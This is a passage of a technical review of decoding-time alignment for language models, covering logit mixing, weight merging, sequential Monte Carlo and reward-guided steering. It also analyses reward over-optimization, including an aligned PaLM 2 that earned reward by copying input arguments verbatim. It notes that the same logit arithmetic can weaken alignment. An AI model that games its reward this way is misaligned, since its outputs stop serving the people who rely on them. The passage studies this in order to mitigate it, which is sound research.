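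For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the extra layer has 222 million parameters. Training it took 50 minutes, compared with 3 hours 35 minutes for the whole model. The next table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests with answers judged by another model. The DeRa column shows results from mixing the SFT model with the fully trained DPO model.

| Model | SFT | Full DPO | Layer, λ = 0.5 | Layer, λ = 1 | Layer, λ = 2 | DeRa, λ = 2 |
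|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.8 | 15.6 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.3 | 45.5 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.6 | 26.2 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 34.3 | 36.3 |

At λ = 1, the extra layer nearly matched full DPO training, and other values of λ changed the alignment strength as intended. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa) at λ = 2 did better on the two larger models and worse on the two smaller ones.

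Qwen2.5 7B's MT-Bench score for the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.53 to 5.58 when the layer's λ was raised from 0.5 to 2. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the preference data, which contains only single-turn conversations. But DeRa used a DPO model trained on the same data and scored 8.28 at λ = 2, so the layer itself is probably part of the problem.

The same design can control how long a model reasons. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on short solutions and then set λ to a negative value, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model reasoned for longer, and its average accuracy on the three math tests rose by nearly 4%.

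This design removes the second model but keeps most of the second pass. It doubles the memory needed to store intermediate results for earlier tokens and slows serving, so it loses one of the main advantages of putting alignment in the weights.

### Merging weights instead of mixing logits

Parameter merging lets a developer choose the mix of rewards after training and still needs only one forward pass per token. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one model per reward, all from the same starting point, then average their weights in the chosen proportions to get an ordinary model of the original size. For a mix of 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, each weight in the merged model is 0.7 times the helpfulness model's weight plus 0.3 times the harmlessness model's.

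They tested this by training LLaMA-7b to summarize text with two rewards. The merged models gave nearly the same trade-off curve as models trained separately for each weighting of the rewards. On a measure of the whole curve, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340 on news articles. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and separate training 1.186.

Merging works because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. For small changes, a network's outputs change roughly in proportion to its weights, so averaging the weights approximates averaging the outputs. Merging takes less compute than mixing outputs, but it usually performs a little worse. In an image-captioning test, Rame and colleagues got better results from mixing the models' predictions, though generation took twice as much compute. Liu and colleagues also report that performance dropped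 when they merged the weights of the two Zephyr models instead of mixing their logits.

Shi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, using three versions of Llama-2 7B trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. They report that MOD, their logit-mixing method, improved the overall reward by 12.8% over merging when the three objectives had equal weight. These are some of the weighted scores:

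| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness, humor) | Mixing logits | Merging weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The 12.8% improvement is the gap between 0.44 and 0.39, but the percentage isn't very meaningful because the zero point of these rewards is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would leave the gap at 0.05 but shrink the improvement to 3.6%. The full results are more useful. Mixing logits won at seven of the ten weightings that combined all three objectives, with an average score of 0.79 against 0.73.

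At all ten weightings, the merged model scored higher than logit mixing on helpfulness and lower on the other two objectives. The same weights therefore have different effects in the two methods, which may explain some of the gap. But logit mixing also did better on the trade-off curves for each pair of objectives, where that difference matters less. In a separate test on the HelpSteer dataset, it beat merging by 1.6 to 4.7 points on an average of five quality scores.

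*EMORL* (2025) found that mixing logits badly damaged fluency and did worse than combining the models' hidden states, the internal results they compute before the logits.

### Why the best model may not lie between the trained ones

Merging relies on the hypothesis that the best model for any mix of rewards has weights somewhere between those of the trained models. Shi and colleagues prove that this can be false under the usual KL penalty.

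Averaging two models' weights can fail to produce the best model for a mix of their rewards. Suppose a toy network has a single weight, w, and gives three tokens logits of w, w² and 0. Training on one reward leaves w at 0, so the logits are 0, 0 and 0. Training on another moves w to 2, so the logits are 2, 4 and 0. The best model for an equal mix of the rewards has the average of these logits, which is 1, 2 and 0. Averaging the weights gives w = 1 and logits of 1, 1 and 0. No other value of w works either, because the first logit is 1 only when w = 1.

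If the logits were w, 2w and 0, merging would give exactly the right answer. A language model's last step is linear in this way because it multiplies the network's internal result by a matrix to get the logits. So merging and logit mixing give identical results when the models differ only in that matrix. But fine-tuning normally changes earlier layers too, and their effects on the logits aren't linear.

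The problem also appears in practice. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *No Pain, More Gain* that some strong merges lie outside the range of ordinary averages, so a developer may have to search for both the proportions and the overall scale.

Shi and colleagues also tested merging after changing one of two models in a way that didn't affect its behavior. They reversed the signs of the numbers called queries and keys in its last two attention layers, which leaves the output unchanged because these layers multiply queries by keys. Logit mixing wasn't affected, but merging became noticeably worse. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point wouldn't cause such a reversal, but the example shows why merging needs models with the same architecture and starting point, while logit mixing only needs a shared vocabulary.

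The theory doesn't determine how large the loss from merging will be, and recent results suggest it can be small. Xie and colleagues merged experts in mathematics, instruction following and agentic tasks, all trained from Qwen3-8B. The best merge kept 98.9% of the experts' gains and took minutes on an ordinary processor, plus some testing to choose its settings. On-policy distillation was about as accurate but needed at least 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as plain fine-tuning on the experts' responses. Merging did worse with smaller models and with experts whose skills overlapped.

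*A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for the close results. For small parameter changes, this kind of distillation has approximately the same objective as a merge that gives more weight to the parameters that most affect the output. But keeping several separate skills is easier than balancing conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the 98.9% may not carry over to alignment.

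### Too many preferences to train for

The main reply from people who mix logits, including Shi and colleagues, is that users can weight even a few objectives in unlimited ways. Sweeping and retraining works if the developer settles on a few strengths, but neither retraining nor distilling a separate model for each user works if every user gets a different mix.

Merging only partly addresses this objection. It creates a new mix without training, but each mix is a separate model to store and load. Logit mixing can instead change the mix from one request to the next using the same few models.

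The two approaches can also work together. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges several value models into one guide, then uses it to steer the main model. The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was almost the same as with separate guides, but the merged guide used much less compute. It still has to run alongside the main model, but adding objectives doesn't increase the number of guides.

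## Does token-by-token mixing give the right distribution?

In general it doesn't, because rescaling after every token only approximates the formulas for whole responses, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge for DeRa and Shi and colleagues for MOD. DeRa's mixture is exact at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where it reproduces one of its two models. At other strengths, the error depends on how much of the response is still undecided when the program picks a token.

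### A worked example

Suppose a model can write only three responses, Ac, Ad and B. It starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. B ends the response, while A is followed by c or d with equal probability. The reference probabilities are therefore 0.25 for Ac, 0.25 for Ad and 0.5 for B. The reward makes exp(r/β) equal to 4 for Ac and 1 for the other two.

Multiplying gives weights of 1, 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 1.75. The aligned model therefore gives Ac a probability of 0.571, Ad 0.143 and B 0.286. It starts with A 71.4% of the time and follows A with c 80% of the time.

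Suppose a developer wants λ = 2. The exact answer squares the factor of 4, so the weights become 0.25 × 16 = 4 for Ac, 0.25 for Ad and 0.5 for B. They sum to 4.75, so Ac has probability 4 / 4.75 = 0.842.

Logit mixing at λ = 2 squares the aligned model's probability for each token, divides by the reference model's, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the first token, this gives 0.714² / 0.5 = 1.020 for A and 0.286² / 0.5 = 0.163 for B, or 0.862 and 0.138 after rescaling. After A, it gives 0.8² / 0.5 = 1.28 for c and 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08 for d, so the rescaled probability of c is 0.941. The probability of Ac is 0.862 × 0.941 = 0.811.

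The tokenwise controller of Mudgal and colleagues uses the expected reward instead. With β = 1, the reward for Ac is log 4, or 1.386, so the expected reward is 0.693 after A and 0 after B. At a strength of 2, the controller multiplies A's probability by exp(2 × 0.693) = 4 and leaves B's unchanged. The resulting weights are 2 and 0.5, so A gets probability 0.8. After A, the weights of c and d have a ratio of 16 to 1, so c again gets 0.941, and Ac gets 0.8 × 0.941 = 0.753.

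| Response | Reference | Exact, λ = 2 | Logit mixing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.811 | 0.753 |
| Ad | 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.047 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.138 | 0.200 |

All three methods give the same result for the choice between c and d. They differ only on the first token, because A can still turn out well or badly.

### Where the error comes from

Choosing the first token correctly requires raising exp(r/β) to the power λ for each continuation, then averaging the results, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. After A, this is the average of 16 and 1, or 8.5. Logit mixing can't treat the continuations separately, because the aligned model's preference for A reflects only the average of exp(r/β), which is 2.5. Mixing raises that average to the power λ and gets 6.25. The controller averages the rewards before exponentiating and gets 4.

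| λ | Exact factor for A | Logit mixing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 8.50 | 6.25 | 4.00 |

The pattern holds for any rewards. When λ is above 1, the average of the powers is at least as large as the power of the average, so mixing undervalues openings whose outcomes vary. When λ is between 0 and 1, the inequality reverses, so mixing overvalues them. The expected-reward controller undervalues them at every strength, including λ = 1.

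The errors in this example are small, but they can be large when a good outcome is rare. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference model earns 1 with 5% probability and 0 otherwise. They prove that, as the KL penalty shrinks, the expected-reward controller always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact solution goes right and earns 1.

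Logit mixing can fail in the same way. Suppose the reference model takes each branch half the time, the aligned model was trained with β = 1, and λ is 10. The exact solution goes right 99.8% of the time, logit mixing 46% and the controller 38%. Training with β = 0.1 would have taught the aligned model to go right, so extrapolating far from the trained strength is riskier than staying close to it. Distilling the token-level mixture, as Zhu and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem.

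The same gap appears in power sampling, which raises one model's probability for each whole response to a power α above 1. The token-level shortcut is to sample at a low temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power α. Suppose token a has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while token b has a probability of 0.6 and ten equally likely continuations. With α = 2, the shortcut picks b 69% of the time, but the exact distribution picks a 82% of the time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the exact rule favors tokens with a few likely continuations and the shortcut favors tokens with many unlikely ones. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the factor missing from the shortcut depends on how likely the continuations are, and the two rules agree on the last token.

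*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real text. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined the results as a product of experts to find people who were both. Multiplying and rescaling at each token gave too much probability to "a great guy", because "a" is a plausible next word after either prompt. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favored "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the whole-answer scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the scores from a prompt that asked for a physicist and author, compared with 0.090 for the token-level scores. The two prompts differ more than a reference model and its aligned version usually would, so this is probably a harder case than DeRa's.

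### Mixing objectives that conflict

MOD's weights sum to 1, but they don't prevent this error. Mixing can overvalue an opening that leads to a good result on either objective but never on both. Take the same three responses, and suppose exp(r/β) has these values:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal mix | Exact probability | Token-level mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.278 |
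| Ad | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.278 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.571 | 0.444 |

B is the best compromise. But each trained model starts with A 55.6% of the time, because A can lead to the ending that model prefers, and so the mixture does too. Shi and colleagues pick the most probable token at each step, so MOD would start with A and miss B. The same problem could have contributed to the poor programming score of their near-equal mix of Tülu models.

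They justify picking tokens this way by changing the problem. They look for the response that is most likely under the reference model among those with a high enough reward, rather than sampling from the best distribution. They then search for that response one token at a time and say that this loses little performance. The table shows a case where this search fails, but not how common such cases are.

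### What MOD guarantees

Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on how much MOD loses because its trained models are imperfect. For each objective, they compare the trained model with the ideal one for the same reward and β. The bound has two conditions:

- For every prompt and response, the log-probabilities of the trained and ideal models differ by at most L.
- The KL divergence from the reference model to each trained model, and to each ideal one, is at most C.

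The mixture then falls short of the best possible performance by at most 2 · exp(C) · L. With L = 0.1, this limit is 0.54 when C is 1 but about 30 when C is 5. They expect C to be small because training penalizes movement away from the reference model and usually stops early. L may be harder to keep small because it covers the worst case among all responses, and errors add up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 1 after 100 tokens.

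The bound applies to a mixture that rescales once over whole responses, so it doesn't cover the error from mixing token by token. The analysis also assumes a setting Shi and colleagues call tabular, in which training can set the probability of each response separately. A real network uses the same weights for every response, so changing the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others.

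MOD also depends on the penalty used in training. The KL penalty has a barrier at zero, meaning its slope becomes infinitely steep as a response's probability approaches zero. The ideal model therefore gives some probability to every response the reference model can write, and a response's reward can be recovered from the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. Without a barrier, the ideal model can give many responses a probability of exactly zero, so the ratio is zero for all of them even if their rewards differ.

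Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four responses and no penalty. The first response earns 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, and the second earns the reverse. The third earns 0.5 on both objectives, and the fourth earns 0 on both. Each model is trained on one objective and puts all its probability on the response that earns 1 on that objective. When the objectives are weighted equally, the third response is best. But the trained models would be identical if the third and fourth responses swapped rewards, so a method that uses only the models cannot determine which of the two is better. Shi and colleagues prove that for any penalty without a barrier, and any method of combining the models, the loss can be arbitrarily large. This result applies to total variation and chi-squared penalties, but not to KL, which PPO and DPO normally use.

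### Judging unfinished text

Another problem with methods such as ARGS is that they score fragments with a reward model trained on finished responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that such a model can give a fragment any score. Its training compares only finished responses, so it can fit the data perfectly however it scores fragments. In the extreme case, it could score every fragment as zero and give the whole reward at the last token, so that steering would change nothing until the response was almost over.

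The theorem shows what could happen, but real networks seem to do better. In Rashid and colleagues' own tests, ARGS improved on unguided sampling, so its fragment scores must have carried some information.

Their remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on partial responses as well as complete ones. It treats the first i tokens of the preferred response as better than the first i tokens of the other. This is often false for an individual pair, since a bad answer can start well. With enough data, though, the scores reflect how likely each opening is to lead to the preferred response. The table shows the average rewards that a separate reward model gave to finished responses, with standard errors of about 0.2 for the first two tasks and 0.1 for the third.

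| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

PARGS was clearly better than ARGS on summaries, but its lead on dialogue was within the margin of error. Best-of-10, which scores only complete responses, won easily on the last two tasks, where the base models were larger.

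PARGS still doesn't sample from the RLHF solution. Rashid and colleagues prove that each token's probability is proportional to the ratio of two different RLHF solutions, one for fragments of the current length and one for fragments a token shorter. They accept this to keep the method fast enough to use.

Another approach is to keep ordinary reward models and change where the text is cut for scoring. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) describes a program that adds tokens until the base model's uncertainty about the next one rises above a threshold, then scores the new segment and decides whether to keep it. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, an ordinary reward model scored text cut at these points almost as accurately as complete responses. This is good evidence against the broad claim that such models can't score partial text, but it doesn't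 show that they can do so accurately after every token.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) reports that training a reward model only for consistency between partial and final scores can damage how well it captures the meaning of the text. The paper's method uses a second reward model to keep the scores close to human preferences, gives short fragments less weight, and drops pairs in which the fragments and full responses disagree.

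### Predicting the right quantity

Even a perfect prediction of the expected reward gives the wrong distribution, as the worked example showed. The correct quantity is the soft value:

V_soft(x, partial response) = β · log [average of exp(r(x, y) / β) over the reference model's completions]

Adding V_soft/β to each token's logit multiplies its probability by exactly the average that the whole-response formula requires. This average is over completions from the reference model, but the formula still accounts for the steered model writing the rest of the response.

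Zhou and colleagues train a network to predict the distribution of final rewards and calculate the soft value from it. The distribution doesn't depend on β, so one network works at every steering strength. For math problems with a reward of 1 or 0, the network only has to predict the chance of a correct answer. To collect training data, they start each solution with the steered model, switch to the reference model at a random point and record the reward. This trains the network on the kinds of partial solutions that steering produces.

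They used a 1-billion-parameter value network to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama models and compared this method with expected-reward guidance. They measured accuracy using one sampled answer per problem.

| Model and test | Unguided accuracy | Expected reward: accuracy | KL | Soft value: accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 6.39 | 78.4 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 7.43 | 85.1 | 3.67 |
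| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 15.27 | 27.1 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 | 8.69 |

The soft value improved accuracy over expected-reward guidance by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but it moved the model less than half as far in KL divergence in all four tests, though only narrowly in one. Expected-reward guidance moves the model further because it favors better tokens more strongly than the exact soft-value rule does. If one token always leads to a correct answer and another does so half the time, then at β = 0.1, the setting used here, the exact rule doubles the odds of the better token, while the expected-reward rule multiplies them by 148. Both rules rank the tokens in the same order, which is probably why accuracy differs so little.

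The same 1-billion-parameter network design also raised Llama 3.1 70B from 60.6 to 63.1 on MATH. Math answers are a favorable case, however, because the reward has only two values. With a wider range of rewards and a small β, rare completions with very high rewards can dominate the average, which is then hard to learn with a limited number of samples.

### Keeping many drafts

Generating several responses and weighting them can also correct the token-level error, without a value function. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a method that samples n finished responses from the reference model, scores each with all the models, and draws one with a probability that depends on its combined score. The error, measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But the reference model may very rarely produce good responses when the target is demanding. Chan and colleagues cite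 a theorem that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the sampling distribution. A divergence of 10 would require roughly e^10, or 22,000, responses.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) starts correcting before the responses are finished. It keeps a set of drafts, often called particles, and extends each with a token from the mixture. For each draft, SMC adds up the mixture's numbers for the next token before rescaling them, and multiplies the draft's weight by that sum. When a few drafts hold most of the total weight, SMC resamples, copying heavy drafts and dropping light ones. At the end, it picks a finished draft with probability proportional to its weight.

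In the worked example at λ = 2, the first sum is 1.020 + 0.163 = 1.184 for every draft, so it doesn't change their relative weights. Drafts that begin with A also have a second sum, 1.28 + 0.08 = 1.36. Out of 1,000 drafts, about 862 begin with A and 138 are B. Weighting the A drafts by 1.36 makes them count as 1,172, which is 89.5% of the new total. Of those, 94.1% continue with c, so Ac gets its exact probability, 0.842.

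*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves the corresponding result for power sampling, that the token-level shortcut is exact only if the product of these sums is the same for every response. Where DeRa's two models give the same next-token probabilities, the sum is 1 and the weight doesn't change. Alignment training leaves these probabilities nearly unchanged for most tokens, so this may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that DeRa behaved much like retrained models.

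Chan and colleagues tested SMC with 10 drafts on products of one model's output distributions under two prompts. When Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, sorted words alphabetically, the token-level product was correct 26.2% of the time and SMC 28.5%. Across their tasks, a closer approximation to the exact product usually came with higher accuracy. But a closer approximation doesn't help if the product is a bad target. On grade-school math, the SMC product of two Qwen prompts scored 77.2%, while the better prompt alone scored 84.8%.

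The extra drafts slow generation considerably. These are average times in seconds to produce one JSON object:

| Model | One prompt | Token-level mixture | SMC, 10 drafts | SMC, 25 drafts | SMC, 75 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Generating 10 drafts takes a little over twice as long as token-level mixing, and 14 to 18 times as long as using one model with one prompt. The approximation stopped improving much at about 10 to 25 drafts, so there was little reason to use 75. For models with different vocabularies, Chan and colleagues run SMC on bytes instead of tokens. This took 76 to 155 seconds with 10 drafts.

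SMC has more trouble with long reasoning than with short outputs such as database queries and JSON objects. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested it on math problems with α = 4 and 64 drafts. The effective sample size, which is 64 when all drafts have equal weight and 1 when a single draft has all the weight, fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the surviving drafts had only six distinct openings among them. Each draft's weight is multiplied by a new factor at every token, so differences in weight grow with length.

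SMC would waste fewer drafts if it could better predict how each one will turn out. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that the ideal guide is again the soft value function, but in practice this has to be learned approximately. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) instead looks ahead by generating trial continuations, and reports better results than SMC without lookahead on three 7-billion-parameter models. On a set of programming problems, SMC without lookahead reached 73% correct with 16 drafts and did not improve further with as many as 128.

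Talwar and colleagues also question whether sampling more exactly helps. A simple method that periodically kept and copied the most likely drafts, without trying to weight them correctly, reproduced most of the gains from SMC. They then fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers could, and its accuracy improved only for some models and tasks. These results may not carry over to alignment, because their target favors responses that are likely under the base model, and that likelihood is a poor proxy for human preferences. The results do show that the earlier gains in reasoning are weak evidence for the value of exact sampling.

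## When steering is too strong or the guide is wrong

Moderate steering usually has the intended effect, but strong steering can garble the text or push it toward something nobody wanted. Sometimes combining the models' logits magnifies small errors in them. In other cases the logits are fine, but the guide's reward leaves out something people care about, so following that reward more closely makes the text worse.

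### What happens at high strengths

Both problems seem to appear in a test of DeRa in which the model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into ordinary prose without adding anything. Liu and colleagues trained a reward model to detect invented content, used it to align PaLM 2 with a β of 0.1, and then varied λ.

In one published example, the model wrote about student loans and bankruptcy from a list of two arguments. At λ = 0.011, which is almost the reference model, it added claims that weren't in the list, such as one about low-income borrowers. At λ = 2, it presented both arguments faithfully in readable sentences. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word, with stray numbers and formatting characters in between.

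Liu and colleagues call the copying reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The reward model may have scored the copied arguments correctly, since they contain nothing invented, but it didn't measure whether the text was natural prose. The stray characters look more like magnified errors. This is a single example, and the alignment training used only 60 prompts, so it shows what can go wrong but not at what steering strength. With Zephyr, the answer about fake credit cards was still a warning at λ = 10, but some of its words ran together.

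In a simpler experiment, a small model received a reward for writing summaries of a certain length, regardless of content. As λ rose, more summaries had the right length, but a judge model rated the summaries lower. Models retrained with smaller values of β also got worse, so the main fault was in the reward, not in the mixing of logits.

### Why errors grow beyond λ = 1

DeRa multiplies the difference between the aligned and reference models' logits by λ and adds the result to the reference model's logits. When λ is between 0 and 1, each mixed logit lies between the two models' logits, so an error in the difference is never amplified. When λ is above 1, the error is amplified in proportion to λ. If the aligned model's logit for a token is too high by 1, the token's odds are too high by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1, 148 at λ = 5 and about 22,000 at λ = 10.

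As with DExperts, very unlikely tokens are the most dangerous, because a tiny change in their probability can produce a large ratio. Suppose alignment raises a sensible token from 0.5 to 0.6 and a junk token from 0.000001 to 0.00001. The table shows their weights before rescaling.

| λ | Sensible token | Junk token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.00001 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 1.24 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3.10 | 10,000 |

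At λ = 2 the junk token is still harmless. At λ = 5 it would appear about once every 15 tokens, and at λ = 10 it would make up almost all of the output.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, met the same problem when they used log ratios to compare Llama models with Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Some of the largest ratios belonged to junk tokens that neither model would write. They solved this by multiplying each log ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, though they used the resulting scores to study the models rather than to steer them. In the example above, the sensible token would score 0.1 and the junk token about 0.00001.

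When steering is too strong, the simplest remedy is to remove unlikely tokens before adding the difference, as DExperts does. Mitchell and colleagues tested a softer filter that keeps these tokens but drops the large model's adjustment to them, leaving each at the low weight the small chat model gave it.

That filter helped little, and a strict one may do harm because it also prevents the large model from promoting a correct answer to which the small model assigns low probability. But Mitchell and colleagues tested it only at normal steering strength, and it should matter more when steering is stronger.

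### Exploiting a scorer's mistakes

Neither remedy would have stopped PaLM 2 from copying, because copied text consists of likely tokens. The copying came from optimizing an incomplete reward too strongly, which is called over-optimization. This also happens in training. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human raters at first preferred summaries from models trained to earn more reward, then liked them less as training continued.

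Stronger selection can backfire in best-of-K. Suppose a reward model is reliable except among the 5% of responses it scores highest, which are bad. The highest-scoring of five drafts comes from that 5% about 23% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so about 92% of the time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

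They built almost exactly this case from 60,000 responses to one prompt, making true quality fall as the score rose among the highest-scored responses. As the number of drafts grew, the quality of the chosen response first improved and then declined. A gentler rule draws a draft with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score times a strength setting, and it did better than best-of-K, which always takes the best-scored draft. When only the top 5% had faulty scores, a well-chosen setting raised average quality by about 10% over best-of-K once there were around 50 drafts.

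A more realistic test used very small reward models trained to imitate a larger one, whose scores stood in for true quality. In several of these runs, quality also rose and then fell as steering got stronger. When a small model's scores moved opposite to true quality throughout, the best choice was not to steer at all.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, which would make the best setting easy to find. The theorem seems too broad as stated. Suppose the responses in the top 0.01% of scores are good, the rest of the top 5% are bad, the rest of the top half are good and the bottom half are bad. If the highest-scoring draft is kept, the chance that it is good is 45% with one draft, 75% with four, 2% with 100 and nearly 100% with 100,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. Real scorers may rarely behave this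 way, but a developer should check a range of settings instead of stopping at the first peak.

Finding the best setting also requires a measure of true quality, such as ratings from people or from a judge that needs too much compute to run on every response. A developer can't rely on the guide's own scores, because they keep rising after quality starts to fall. Under the gentler rule, quality peaks when higher scores no longer go with higher quality among the responses it selects. Once developers know the best setting, they can lower the strength without retraining, which is an advantage over alignment in the weights.

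These experiments selected among complete responses. Blockwise control selects many times within one response, so it has more chances to pick an overrated draft.

### Whose values the guide carries

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* that methods acting on a model's output "inherit the implicit value representation of their guiding models". If a small guide learned something its developers never intended, a large model steered by it will tend to show it too.

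Christian and colleagues provide good evidence that guides carry such unintended values. They took ten leading reward models, all built on either Llama or Gemma, and had them score single words as answers to 54 questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scored answers included five relationship words and no achievement words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for the Llama-based models.

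The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings. It was also present in the pretrained models' logits before any preference training. So two developers could train reward models on the same human judgments, but start from different pretrained models and end up steering toward somewhat different values. One-word answers are an artificial test, though, and the study doesn't measure how much the difference would change a steered model's ordinary responses.

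The objection is strongest for reward models and value functions, which start from a pretrained model and have nothing subtracted from them. With an expert and an anti-expert from the same family, subtraction should cancel much of what both learned in pretraining, leaving whatever fine-tuning taught the expert, good or bad. Models trained with RLHF learn from the same kinds of reward model, so moving alignment into the weights doesn't avoid the problem.

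Chen and colleagues propose a separate module that reads the main model's internal states, estimates how safe the text is becoming, and inserts extra vectors that the model attends to as if they were tokens. They report that it generally cuts harm scores by more than 70%. A separate module may apply values more consistently, but somebody still has to choose those values. In this case they came from the module's training text, which others had labeled as safe or harmful.

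The same arithmetic can weaken alignment as well as strengthen it, so access to a model's logits matters for safety.

### Removing only the unsafe tokens

If strong steering damages text, one option is to steer less often. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which adds vectors to a model's internal activations, reports that perplexity and repetition rise steadily with the number of tokens steered. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) try to steer only when a response is becoming unsafe.

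A trained value function predicts the chance that the finished response will be safe. The program draws a token from the base model and keeps it if the predicted chance is above a threshold. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest predicted chance if none do. Tokens above the threshold therefore keep their relative probabilities. The table uses invented numbers to compare this method, with a threshold of 0.5, to the exponential rule used in controlled decoding, with a steering strength of 10.

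| Next token | Base model | Chance of safe response | Filtered | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Both rules almost eliminate C, but the exponential rule also shifts probability from B to A, although A and B are both safe. If the value function overrated B at 1.0, the exponential rule would raise B to 0.45. The filter's output wouldn't change, because errors affect it only when they move a token across the threshold.

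There is also a limit on how many safe responses the filter changes needlessly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses would be safe without the filter, and the threshold is 0.5. If the predictions are exact, responses that fall below the threshold would end up unsafe at least half the time. Only 100 responses are unsafe, so at most 100 of the 900 safe ones, or 11%, can fall below it. Real predictions aren't exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using other responses known to be safe. They record the lowest prediction in each one and set the threshold so that no more than a target share of these responses would have triggered the filter.

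These are their results, in percent, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Target share | Safe | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.0 | – | 100 |
| 5 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 83.2 |
| 25 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 63.6 |
| 45 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 44.2 |
| 65 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 31.4 |
| 85 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 12.8 |

The strictest limit on needless changes gave no safety benefit. At a target of 45%, unsafe responses fell from 16% to 6.5%, but the filter changed more than half of all responses, most of which must have been safe already. The other steering methods in the comparison changed every response. The helpfulness scores are hard to interpret because the judge counted a refusal as unhelpful even when the request was harmful, so part of the decline may come from appropriate refusals.

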